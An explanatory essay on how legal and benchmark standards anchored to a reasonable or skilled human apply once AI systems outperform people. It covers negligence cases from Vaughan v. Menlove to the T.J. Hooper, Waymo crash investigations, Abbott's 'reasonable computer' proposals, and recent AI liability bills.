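# Standards built on a hypothetical competent human when AI surpasses that human

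## How a standard built on an imagined human works

Many rules for judging skilled work rely on a comparison with a human. A court deciding whether a driver was careless compares the driver with a reasonable person, an imagined person of ordinary prudence. Patent examiners measure an invention against an imagined worker of ordinary skill in the field. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) often report its score beside that of a group of people. These comparisons date from a time when a competent human was the best performer available, or close to it. That is no longer true for some tasks, and lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about what should happen to a standard once a machine outperforms the human in it.

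A small example is a crash described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the street in front of it. A driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries.

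Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. By Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the human driver's collision would have had more than five times as much energy.

The machine did better than the human on those terms. But Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in automated vehicle safety, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have already adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would never have needed the panic stop. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also considered the car's behavior before it braked. Five days after the crash,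 it opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at that hour, according to the opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

Koopman's reply doesn't contradict Waymo's figures but disputes the comparison. The comparison has four parts: a reference human (the imagined or sampled person who serves as the point of comparison), some facts about the case, what is compared, and an assessor (the person or body that makes the comparison). Waymo's reference human is a driver who never looks away. Its facts begin when the child comes into view, it compares impact speeds, and the assessor is the company, using a computer model. Koopman's reference human noticed the school some time earlier, and Koopman compares whether an emergency arose at all. At NHTSA, the assessor is a federal defects investigator.

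So "better than a human" can be true for one reference human and unproven for another, even in the same crash. The reference human also doesn't have to resemble any real driver. Waymo's (2022) model driver is sober and always has their eyes on the danger, and the company said that such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population".

### Four standards and three jobs

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The level of care it requires, called the standard of care, is that of an imagined reasonable person. A jury in the United States, or a judge in England, usually decides whether someone met it. The reasonable person differs from the average person. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) gives the example of texting while driving, which the average person may occasionally do but the reasonable person would not. British and United Nations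 rules for automated vehicles use a closely related figure, the careful and competent driver.

When the defendant is a doctor or an engineer, the reference human becomes a competent member of that profession. Few judges know what a competent anesthetist would do, so expert witnesses tell them. Under English law, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, doctors are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts (the *Bolam* test of 1957), provided that the opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997).

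Under patent law, an application fails if the examiner concludes that the invention would have been obvious to the skilled person. The full term is "person having ordinary skill in the art", which American lawyers shorten to PHOSITA. This imagined worker knows the prior art, meaning everything already public in the field, and is competent but not an inventor. European patent offices call obviousness a lack of inventive step.

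An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Researchers give it to a defined group of people, record their score as the human baseline, and then give the same test to an AI system. The reference human here is a sample of real people, and the grader uses an answer key that other people wrote or chose. One variant measures each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

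The reference human does a different job in these standards, and being outperformed has a different effect on each.

- In negligence and professional care the human is a **minimum to be met**. A machine that surpasses the human meets the standard every time, and the standard then cannot separate a well-made machine from one whose makers skipped a cheap improvement.
- In patent law the human is a **level to be exceeded**. Once machines exceed it routinely, results that cost almost no effort pass as inventions, unless examiners imagine the skilled person with the machine in hand.
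- In a benchmark the human is a **unit of measurement**. Past that point researchers run short of people who can supply the next reading or check the answers.

### Why the law imagines a person

English judges settled on an imagined person as their standard in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a dispute over a haystack. The defendant had stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to the plaintiff's cottages. Damp hay can heat up and catch fire without a spark, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when told to take the stack down, he answered that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the stack as a precaution, but it caught fire and the cottages burned down.

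The trial judge told the jury to measure the defendant against a prudent man. On appeal, the defendant's lawyer argued that the jury should instead have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since nobody should be liable for the misfortune of limited intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected the argument because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The defense also complained that "ordinary prudence" was too vague to apply, and Tindal replied that juries had always managed to apply it. He offered no evidence for this beyond long practice, and it was easier to believe when the jurors, the defendant and the imagined prudent man were all human.

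Berz gives two modern reasons for an objective standard. People can rely on a common level of care from strangers without knowing each person's peculiarities, and courts don't have to fit a separate duty to each defendant's mind. The law makes exceptions for children and for some disabilities. Richard Posner, an American judge and economist whom Berz cites on the second reason, thought the cost of measuring individuals was the only justification. If Posner is right, the case for an imagined comparator is weaker for driverless cars, because they carry cameras and their makers can test one system thousands of times. The reliance argument does not weaken in the same way, because a parent at a school gate still needs to know what to expect of a passing car, whether a person or a machine is driving.

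The usual definition of the reasonable person comes from the Court of Exchequer's *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (1856). A water company had laid a main with a fire plug that worked well for 25 years. Then one of the most severe frosts on record blocked the plug with ice, and water forced its way into the plaintiff's house. A jury found for the plaintiff, but the appeal judges reversed the verdict. Baron Alderson defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not. He reasoned that such a man prepares for the temperatures of ordinary years.

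During argument Alderson wondered whether any man could have foreseen the accident. The plaintiff's lawyer replied, "A scientific man could have foreseen it," but lost the case. The reference human in *Blyth* therefore limits what the law can demand, as well as setting a minimum. Baron Martin added that holding the company liable without negligence would make it an insurer, which is roughly what lawyers now call strict liability. A forecasting system that outdoes every engineer is, in effect, the lawyer's scientific man. On the reasoning of 1856, a water company would not be careless merely because such a system existed. It might be if the system were cheap and on sale, and the law has a way to account for that.

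### A fixed name with changing content

Berz points out that lawyers use "standard of care" to mean two things. One is the benchmark, the reasonable person, which stays the same. The other is the list of acts the benchmark requires at a given time, such as using or not using a particular device. This list changes with what society can legitimately expect. Much confusion about AI and negligence comes from not distinguishing the two. A court can begin to require doctors or drivers to use a machine while keeping the reasonable person as the benchmark.

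The usual example concerns radios on tugboats. In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia. They passed the shelter of the Delaware breakwater around midnight on March 8 in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day, and lost two barges. Four other tugs that had left the same afternoon with similar tows all took shelter at the breakwater. The masters of three of them testified that they had heard government weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their masters' private radios, and neither worked properly.

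In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), no statute required the tugs involved to carry radios, so the trial judge, Judge Coxe of the Southern District of New York, turned to custom, meaning what members of a trade usually do. He relied on a tug master's estimate that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had radios, found the practice almost universal, and concluded that owners had a duty to supply working sets. He wrote that the standard of seaworthiness changes with advancing knowledge. He also repeated another judge's observation that courts rarely find the "ordinarily prudent man" in the flesh, though this case had several real examples, whose tugs were tied up behind the breakwater.

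The appeal court reached the same result from nearly the opposite reading of the evidence. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), found no general custom, because only one line equipped its tugs with radio receivers and the others left the matter to their crews. He held the owners liable anyway, because a good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Hand wrote that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

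The trade in this case was divided, since some tugs had radios and some did not. Hand thought the first group right and the others "too slack". The court therefore did not condemn an entire industry for following its own custom, although people often remember it that way. Hand's remark about a lagging trade was a general principle, and it has lasted. Under that principle, a court can find that a reasonable person would have used a new machine even if the industry has declined to buy it.

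A radio made the tug master better informed, but the master still decided where to steer. The prudent tug owner of 1932 therefore differed from the prudent tug owner of 1900 only in having one more piece of equipment. It is harder to update the standard by adding equipment when the new device does the master's job.

### Weighing a precaution

Fifteen years later Hand put the reasoning into algebra. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat if anyone on board had noticed the leak. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving the precaution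 out is negligent when

B < P × L.

Hand supplied no figures, but invented ones show how the Hand formula works. Suppose that a working radio costs a tug owner $100 a year. Without it, the tug has a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing a barge that a forecast would have saved, and the barge and its cargo are worth $40,000. P × L is then $200, more than the cost of the radio, so going without it is negligent. If the chance were 1 in 500, P × L would be $80 and the owner could reasonably do without. But if the radio's annual cost then fell to $50, going without it would be negligent even at 1 in 500, although neither the danger at sea nor the prudence of tug owners had changed. Cheaper and better machines thus change what the standard requires.

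No human appears in the formula, but somebody has to supply P and L. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, lists the same factors in words: the "foreseeable" likelihood of harm, its "foreseeable" severity, and the burden of precautions. "Foreseeable" here means foreseeable to a reasonable person, so the law cannot drop that person and keep only the arithmetic. A machine that sees risks no person could see would use different values for P and L.

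Courts also do not treat the formula as a calculation. Berz describes the English equivalent as a framework for judgment. Hand himself wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and being confined to a barge is a burden with no obvious price. He also allowed that custom might properly decide whether an attendant had to sleep aboard at night.

### Superior skill counts against its owner

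*Vaughan* established that a defendant's poor judgment does not lower the standard. Unusual ability, however, can require a defendant to do more. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained this superior-skill rule in *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), a case about a road accident. A truck driver with 31 years' experience was driving a 65-foot semi-trailer when he collided with a car at a wet intersection. Experts told the jury that an empty trailer takes longer to stop, and that truck drivers learn to cut their speed by a third on wet pavement, which this driver had not done. The trial judge told the jurors to consider what a reasonable semi-trailer driver, with the knowledge such drivers have, would have done. The jurors put 65 percent of the fault on the truck driver, who appealed, arguing that the judge had imposed a heightened standard.

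The court disagreed. Everyone owes ordinary care "under the circumstances", and a person's special knowledge or skill is one of those circumstances. A truck driver who knows about wet roads has to use that knowledge, and doing so only meets the ordinary standard.

The distinction is subtle. The court quotes an official comment to the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which the standard becomes "that of a reasonable man with such superior attributes". An intermediate court in the same case had worried that jurors might understand the instruction as setting a higher standard for truckers. In practice, the standard keeps its name, but the assessor imagines a more capable person when applying it.

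English law has a similar rule for employers. *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* (1968) held that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions (XpertHR). The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case about factory noise and hearing loss. It made employers with average knowledge liable from January 1988 and three better-informed ones liable from late 1983 (The National Archives, 2011). The Supreme Court allowed the employers' appeal, so those dates no longer stand, but Berz cites its decision for the rule that the law attributes above-ordinary knowledge to a defendant who has it.

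If this rule applied to machines, Waymo's 14 mph figure would do little to settle the case. The car saw the child at once and braked faster than a person could, so a court would ask whether it had used those abilities, and any map data about the school, as a reasonable driver with the same abilities and information would. But the rule was made for people, and a car is not a legal person with a duty of care. The defendant would be a company, whose own knowledge and skill lie in designing cars. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has proposed judging the machine's conduct directly and, in time, judging people against the machine. Without such a change, superior skill raises the standard only for a defendant who has it.

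### Where machines are ahead, and where they are not

In medicine, AI's clearest leads over doctors are on narrow diagnostic tasks. Berz cites a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of published-style case studies, while experienced physicians managed less than a quarter of that rate. Google's software outperformed experts at reading mammograms in 2020, and a 2025 study across several medical centers found that neural networks were better than expert examiners at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound. Berz accepts these results but doubts how reliably such systems perform in ordinary clinics, and argues that greater accuracy alone cannot create a duty to follow the machine.

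The evidence on driving is more mixed. In *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record*, Perez (2026) reported in October that Waymo's record was improving, with caveats. Axios noted that at least one insurer, Lemonade, had looked at Tesla's data and judged its driving software safe enough for a 50 percent rate cut. Yet every learner driver has to know to stop for a school bus with its arms out, and on November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026).

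One of the earlier school bus incidents shows how much the result depends on which human driver is used for comparison. The trucking magazine Land Line reported from the NTSB's findings that a Waymo car resumed driving after a remote human assistant answered "No" to its query, and that it passed a bus whose arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus. The Waymo did about as well as several of the drivers on that road, but it failed to meet the standard of a careful and competent driver.

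## Negligence law when a machine is safer than a reasonable person

Ryan Abbott proposes judging machines by their conduct and, in time, judging people against machines. The first part concerns who should pay when a driverless car hurts someone, and the second concerns who should pay when a human driver hurts someone and a driverless car would not have. A court or legislature could settle these questions separately.

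### When the machine causes the accident

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) starts from a difference in how American law treats people and products. If a human driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to prove that the driver was careless. If a driverless car does the same, the pedestrian can sue its maker under product liability law and only has to prove that the car was defective, however careful the maker was. Abbott classes this as strict liability and considers it easier to establish than negligence. Makers pass their legal costs on to customers, so a taxi company would have a reason to prefer a human driver to a computer that otherwise cost the same, even if the company was never sued and the computer hurt fewer people.

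Abbott would move a machine from strict liability to negligence once its maker proved that it was safer, on average, than a person. The court would examine what the machine did, not how the company designed it. Because a machine owns nothing, its maker and the rest of the supply chain would pay damages, but only if a reasonable person who did the same thing would have been negligent. Abbott (2020), in *Reasonable Robots*, adds that a test of conduct would be simpler to administer than a test of design.

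Abbott uses three crane accidents to show where the negligence rule would apply. In one, a human operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passerby, which is negligence. In another, a crane tips over in normal use, and its maker is strictly liable. He then imagines a crane run by a computer that makes the same mistake as the human operator. Current law treats the computer's mistake like the tipping crane, since both involve a defective product. Abbott would treat it like the operator's mistake, because the computer had taken over the operator's job. The rule would cover only work that a person could have done, so in a driverless taxi it would apply to the driving software, while the engine would stay under product liability.

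The maker has to prove only that its machine is safer than a person on average. Abbott imagines a car that avoids most collisions better than people do but hits white cars more often. He would still apply negligence to a crash with a white car, because the total number of crashes falls. Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and asks whether a human could understand a machine's mistake, work around it and limit the damage. In Abbott's example, people could work around the problem only if they knew that the car hit white cars more often.

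Abbott's rule takes some account of this, because the average decides only whether negligence applies. The court would still judge the particular collision by what a reasonable person would have done, and a reasonable person would have noticed a white car. He likewise says that diagnostic software that beats doctors overall but does worse on lung cancer would probably be liable for missing a cancer that a doctor should have detected.

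A maker could also lose the benefit of the rule. Suppose Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles and the victims proved the real figure was one per 50 million. Abbott's figure for human drivers is about one death per 100 million miles, so Tesla's cars would be more dangerous than human drivers and Tesla would again face strict liability.

### The case for encouraging automation

This is meant to get safer machines into use sooner, even if makers then have less reason to perfect them. Abbott illustrates the trade-off with two vehicles that each cover 10 billion miles, one driven by a human who kills one person per 100 million miles and the other by a computer that kills one per billion. Together they kill 110 people. Making the computer ten times safer lowers the total only to 101, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer lowers it to 20.

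The arithmetic supports replacing human drivers, but it doesn't show that strict liability prevents the replacement. Suppose that half of the deaths human drivers cause lead to a successful negligence claim. Human drivers then generate 50 paid claims over 10 billion miles, while the computer generates 10 even if its maker has to pay for every death. The computer is cheaper to insure despite the harsher rule. On these figures, strict liability puts the computer at a disadvantage only if it is less than twice as safe as a person, though that threshold would be higher if awards against companies were larger than awards against drivers. So Abbott's argument is strongest for machines that are only slightly safer than people and gets weaker as they improve. Abbott himself writes that computers will eventually cause so little harm that the choice between the two rules won't matter economically.

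His starting point also needs a qualification. As Dean Ball notes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products liability changed the test for defective designs in 1998. Under the new test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its usefulness, usually compared with an alternative design the maker could have adopted. That is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Every car of a given model runs the same software, so a bad driving decision will usually look like a design problem.

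In states that follow the Restatement, makers are already exempt from much of the strict liability that Abbott wants to remove. His proposal would change the comparison, so that courts would, at least for a time, compare the machine with a person rather than with a better machine, as they do now.

### A sensor left off the car

Suppose a driverless car is traveling at 40 mph, or about 59 feet per second, when a child runs into the road 90 feet ahead. If braking alone takes 75 feet, a human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would stop after about 163 feet. The driverless car reacts in less than half a second and stops after 100 feet. It still hits the child, but much less hard than an attentive human driver would have.

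Suppose also that the maker had left out a $50 sensor that would have cut the stopping distance to 85 feet. Fitting it to 100,000 cars would have cost $5 million and prevented five injuries like this one, each causing a $2 million loss. If the maker had to pay for every injury its cars caused, it would have fitted the sensor, spending $5 million to save $10 million. It would also have fitted the sensor if courts compared its design with a feasible alternative. But if the court asks only what a reasonable person would have done, the maker owes nothing with or without the sensor, so it saves $5 million by leaving it off. The superior-skill rule is little help here because it requires a driver to use the abilities it has, and the car used all of them.

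Abbott thinks makers would keep improving their machines under negligence, since they could still lose cases, and he would let regulators set minimum safety levels if the public wanted more safety. But the risk of losing cases gives makers no reason to fit this sensor, which prevents only crashes for which they are not liable. His better answer is that the human comparison is temporary. Once machines become the standard for people, they also become the standard for one another, so a court could judge a self-driving Audi by the stopping distances of self-driving Volvos. But he would not hold a machine to a higher standard than a human defendant doing the same work, and he expects that in some industries the change could take decades. Until then, only customers or regulators could get makers to fit the sensor.

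The injured child's family can also complain that a standard based on a person excuses every crash by a machine that equals people at everything and surpasses them at some things, since such a machine has only the crashes that no careful person could have avoided. In Abbott's example with two computer drivers, 20 people die instead of 110, and possibly none of the 20 families receives anything from the maker. He replies that most people would rather avoid an injury than improve their chances of compensation, and that they can buy insurance. The first point is surely true of the public as a whole, before anyone knows who will be hit, but it doesn't help the people who are hit. The second doesn't help a child, who hasn't chosen an insurance policy.

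A legislature could also pay victims without deciding who was careless. The US vaccine injury fund does this, and Abbott cites it as evidence that protecting manufacturers from liability encouraged vaccine development. With such a fund, a government could promote safer machines and still compensate the people they injure.

### Keeping negligence but judging the developer

Other defenders of negligence do not want to replace the reasonable person with the machine. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The test is whether the company took reasonable care in building and releasing the model. One reason to prefer negligence is that it better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer and its customers.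 If a company had to pay for all the harm its model did but could charge for only part of the benefit, it might hold back a model that would leave the public better off.

Proving that a developer was careless is hard when the company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would therefore borrow a malfunction rule from product liability. If a model did something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. In the sensor example, the family would have to persuade a court that people may legitimately expect a driverless car to stop within 90 feet. That expectation could rise as cars improved, even though human reaction times will stay the same.

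Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, and concludes that liability needs to be combined with pre-release regulation.

According to a summary on the web page of the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to write principles for courts, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that the many scholars who favor strict liability overlook how much wider liability would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance. These scholars favor strict liability because a victim can't easily prove fault in a system whose decisions are opaque. But part of what victims gain would be spent on running the compensation system. This objection is stronger for minor injuries, which people's own insurance may cover cheaply, than for a $2 million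 loss.

### When a person causes the accident

Abbott also claims that once machines are safer than people and practical to use, courts should hold people to what a machine would have done. In his example, a driver is traveling at 40 mph on dry pavement when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead, and the driver can't stop in time. Today the driver might not be liable, because a reasonable person couldn't have stopped either. Under Abbott's rule, the child's lawyer would show the jury that the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software is driving, and the driver would lose.

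Abbott argues that this test is more objective than the existing one. Engineers can rerun a car's software under the same conditions, so jurors would not have to imagine how distracted or how quick a prudent driver might be. He is clearly right about stopping distances. The test is harder to apply when the driver's mistake came earlier, such as taking a busy street past a school at drop-off time, because a different route would have meant different traffic and there would be no single event to replay. The parties would also have to agree on which version of the software to test, since updates change it.

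The victim would have to prove that a machine could have done the task and that the defendant could practicably have used one. Abbott would not apply the machine standard if

- no such machine existed at the time of the accident
- none was available to the defendant
- it was prohibitively expensive
- some other interest outweighed automation, such as a regulation that required a human operator.

### A worked example of a duty to use the machine

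A simpler way for negligence law to account for safer machines is to keep the reasonable person standard and ask whether a reasonable person would have used one. The Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, can be applied to that decision.

Suppose that a self-driving system costs a driver $1,000 a year more than an ordinary car. It reduces the yearly chance of causing a serious injury from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500, and the loss from such an injury is $2 million. The relevant probability is the reduction, because the machine leaves some of the risk in place:

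1/500 − 1/2,500 = 0.0020 − 0.0004 = 0.0016

0.0016 × $2,000,000 = $3,200

The system costs $1,000 a year and prevents $3,200 of expected loss, so on these figures driving without it is negligent. That would change if the system cost more than $3,200 a year or if, at $1,000, it reduced the risk by less than 1 in 2,000.

If no dealer will sell the driver such a car, the driver has not omitted an available precaution, and the ordinary human standard applies. The victim's lawyer could still argue that the driver should have stayed off the road. Not driving would remove the whole 1 in 500 risk, an expected loss of $4,000 a year. But if it would cost the driver $10,000 a year in wages, driving is reasonable.

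A driver who can't afford $1,000 is in a more difficult position. The system costs the same whoever buys it, so the formula still favors buying it. The objective standard doesn't allow for slow reflexes or poor judgment, and it isn't obvious why it should allow for a low income. Abbott's exceptions are ambiguous here. His example of an unreasonable price is a perfectly safe car that costs $1 million, which would fail the formula for almost any driver. But he also requires that automation be practicable "for the defendant", and a court could read this as excusing someone too poor to buy an ordinary machine.

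If drivers who couldn't afford a self-driving car were exempt from the machine's standard, their victims would have a claim only if the driver was careless by human standards, as is the case now. Without the exemption, these drivers' insurers would pay more claims and raise their premiums. Abbott expects insurance for conventional cars to become prohibitively expensive compared with insurance for self-driving ones. People who couldn't afford a self-driving car would then be the first to be priced out of driving.

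### Using a machine or matching it

Abbott rejects this alternative, a reasonable person using an autonomous computer. His counterexample is a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a human in general but only half as safe on ice. A woman driving herself crashes on black ice, although she drove as well as a reasonable person could. Under Abbott's own rule she isn't liable, because the computer would probably have crashed too. Under the alternative, he argues, she is liable for driving herself instead of using the generally safer machine, even though she was the better driver in those conditions.

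This overlooks the normal requirement in negligence law that the careless act must have caused the harm. If the computer would also have crashed on the ice, her decision not to use it did not cause the accident, and she should win under either test. Once causation is included, a court must consider what the machine would have done under either rule.

The two tests still differ over what a driver had to know. A court that asks whether the driver should have used the machine judges that decision by the prices and safety figures available at the time, while a court that compares the driver with the machine looks at the moment of the crash. If a driver reasonably believed, on the published evidence, that the machine was no safer, but later data show that it would have avoided the collision, Abbott's comparison makes the driver liable unless one of his exceptions applies. The reasonable person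 standard does not. Abbott replies that drivers can't be expected to know how software performs on each type of road, but that is a good reason not to blame them when they guess wrong, which favors the reasonable person standard he rejects.

### A standard that nobody can meet

People cannot react in less than half a second, however hard they try, which is the obvious objection to comparing them with machines. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) raises the related worry that AI systems might one day write laws that demand "stratospheric standards of care", for instance by requiring people to guard against an unfathomable number of risks. Legal philosophers usually hold that the rule of law requires laws that people can obey in practice. A human-written rule that held drivers to a machine's reflexes would also fail this requirement.

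Abbott answers that negligence law has always held some people to a standard they cannot meet. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a Minnesota case that he cites, a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. The driver was liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped, and the court suggested that someone with such infirmities should perhaps not drive at all. Abbott sees a good driver in a world of better machines as being in the same position as a bad driver today. He thinks it is less unfair to hold people liable when they have done their best than to leave a victim without compensation for an injury that a robot would have avoided. Under this rule, people could still drive if they valued it enough to pay for the damage they caused.

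The comparison with *Roberts* is only partly convincing. Most drivers in 1919 could meet the standard, so they could use it to decide how to drive, and it also determined who should stay off the road. A standard that no human can meet can affect only whether people drive, which makes it effectively strict liability. Abbott acknowledges this, saying that his rule would make people "essentially strictly liable".

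Holding human drivers to the machine's standard is slightly narrower than strict liability, since a driver who hits black ice is not liable if the machine would also have crashed. The rule is still not honest toward the defendant, because a finding of negligence implies that someone behaved badly, and a driver who did everything humanly possible did not. A legislature that wanted human drivers to bear the cost of their accidents could require that directly, without telling jurors to call them careless.

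Abbott's two proposals are also in tension over compensation. When a machine causes an injury, he argues that reducing accidents matters more than paying the victim, but when a human driver causes one, he argues that the victim's need for payment outweighs the driver's blamelessness. Both positions encourage people to switch to machines, which fits his main aim of reducing accidents. They are harder to reconcile as an account of fairness between the person who causes an injury and the person who suffers it.

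### Which machine?

If a machine replaces the reference human, somebody has to choose which machine. Abbott mentions the customary, the average and the safest technology as possible standards but doesn't choose between them. The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn has worked on a standard designed for machines. *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2019) examines when product liability should apply to algorithms that make decisions. Elsewhere, Chagal-Feferkorn points out that applying different rules to humans and machines can produce anomalous results when a human driver and a driverless car are involved in the same collision, or a doctor and a medical algorithm in the same misdiagnosis. In a later article, Chagal-Feferkorn concludes that courts can generally apply reasonableness to self-learning algorithms, and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the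 differences between human and machine decisions.

The case of the child at 90 feet shows how much depends on the choice. The car stops in 100 feet. Suppose that is typical of driverless cars on sale, and the best of them stops in 85.

| Replacement anchor | What the assessor asks | Result for the car's maker | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reasonable person) | Could a careful human have stopped? | Not liable | Gives no reason to improve beyond human ability |
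| Typical machine | Would most driverless cars have stopped? | Not liable | The whole industry may lag |
| Best available machine | Would any driverless car have stopped? | Liable | Ignores cost and trade-offs |
| Person using a machine | Should the owner have used this car? | No answer | Judges owners and drivers, not makers |
| Cost and benefit | Would a fix have cost less than the harm it prevented? | Liable if the fix was cheap enough | The maker holds most of the evidence |
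| Strict liability | Did the car cause the injury? | Liable | Raises insurance costs and may delay useful machines |

The typical machine is the easiest of these to identify, and a standard based on it rises as the industry improves. But a whole trade can be too slow to adopt something useful, which is the weakness Learned Hand saw in relying on custom among tugboat owners. Market concentration makes this worse. Suppose one company's cars cover 90 percent of all driverless miles and cause five injuries per million miles, while its competitors' cars cause two. The average is 4.7, and the dominant company can nearly meet it without improving because its own cars account for most of the miles being averaged.

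Using the best available machine as the standard avoids that problem but creates another. One car may be best at seeing pedestrians at night and another at braking in rain. A maker would then lose every case in which some competitor's car would have avoided the crash, even though no car on the market could have avoided all of those crashes. The best car may also cost ten times as much as the others. A court could ask whether the defendant could have matched the best machine at a reasonable price, but it would then be weighing costs against benefits, and the best machine would only be evidence that an improvement was possible.

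The 85-foot car seems most useful as evidence in a cost-benefit test. It proves that a shorter stopping distance is achievable, and the sensor's price of $50 per car shows that the maker should have achieved it. At $500 per car, the sensors would have cost $50 million in total, far more than the $10 million of harm, and the maker would not have been at fault. Although the assessor has to name a particular improvement, estimate its effect and put a value on the injuries, mostly using figures that belong to the company, nobody has to decide which machine is the reasonable one.

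Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for a standard of care, and use it to trace fault to developers, deployers and users. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), doubt that any single rule will work. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use of AI and the type of harm. They also argue that courts can often deal with opaque AI systems, because they can apply tests such as reasonable conduct and defective design without knowing how the system reached its decision. Varying the rule by use suits the difference between driverless cars and general-purpose agents. A driverless car repeats one task that people also do, so a court can measure its results, whereas a general-purpose agent may do something for which there is no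 typical machine and no obvious human equivalent.

### Bills in Rhode Island and Congress

At least one state legislature has considered a standard based on a human. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), introduced as H 8052 in February, would make developers liable for some injuries caused by their AI systems regardless of how careful the developers had been, much as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness. The injury must result from conduct that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the system may be at fault. The bill is strict toward the company but judges the machine by a human standard, much as Abbott suggested.

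The developer also has an "absolute defense" if its system met the standard of care for humans performing the same function. The defense covers all liability, "including liability under the common law or existing statutes". Read literally, this would defeat the family's claim over the missing sensor, even if the design was defective under ordinary product liability law. The previous year's version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), offered the same defense only against strict liability, so a claim that the developer itself had been careless could have survived.

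According to a statement from the Rhode Island General Assembly, the sponsors wanted to help victims, who they believed would struggle to prove that developers were negligent. The 2026 wording would help them as long as machines make mistakes that careful people don't. As the machines improved, the defense would succeed more often, and victims could end up worse off than without the law.

The technology industry objected to the bill for a different reason. In testimony for the trade group TechNet, Gilrein (2026) said that liability without regard to care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures", and preferred a negligence rule. This argument is hard to accept as stated, because a developer that has to pay for injuries saves money by preventing them, and the bill lets a developer avoid liability if its system behaves as well as a careful person. According to BillTrack50's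 *RI H8052* (2026), a committee recommended on March 26 that the bill be held for further study.

Proposals in Congress rely more on product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, as the Office of Senator Josh Hawley explains in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill prescribes no particular steps for developers and relies on the threat of liability to make them design safely. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) compares the bill's structure to the European Union's new Product Liability Directive and notes that Americans have traditionally left product liability to the states. Another proposal, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take care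 to prevent foreseeable harm, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported in March 2026 in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

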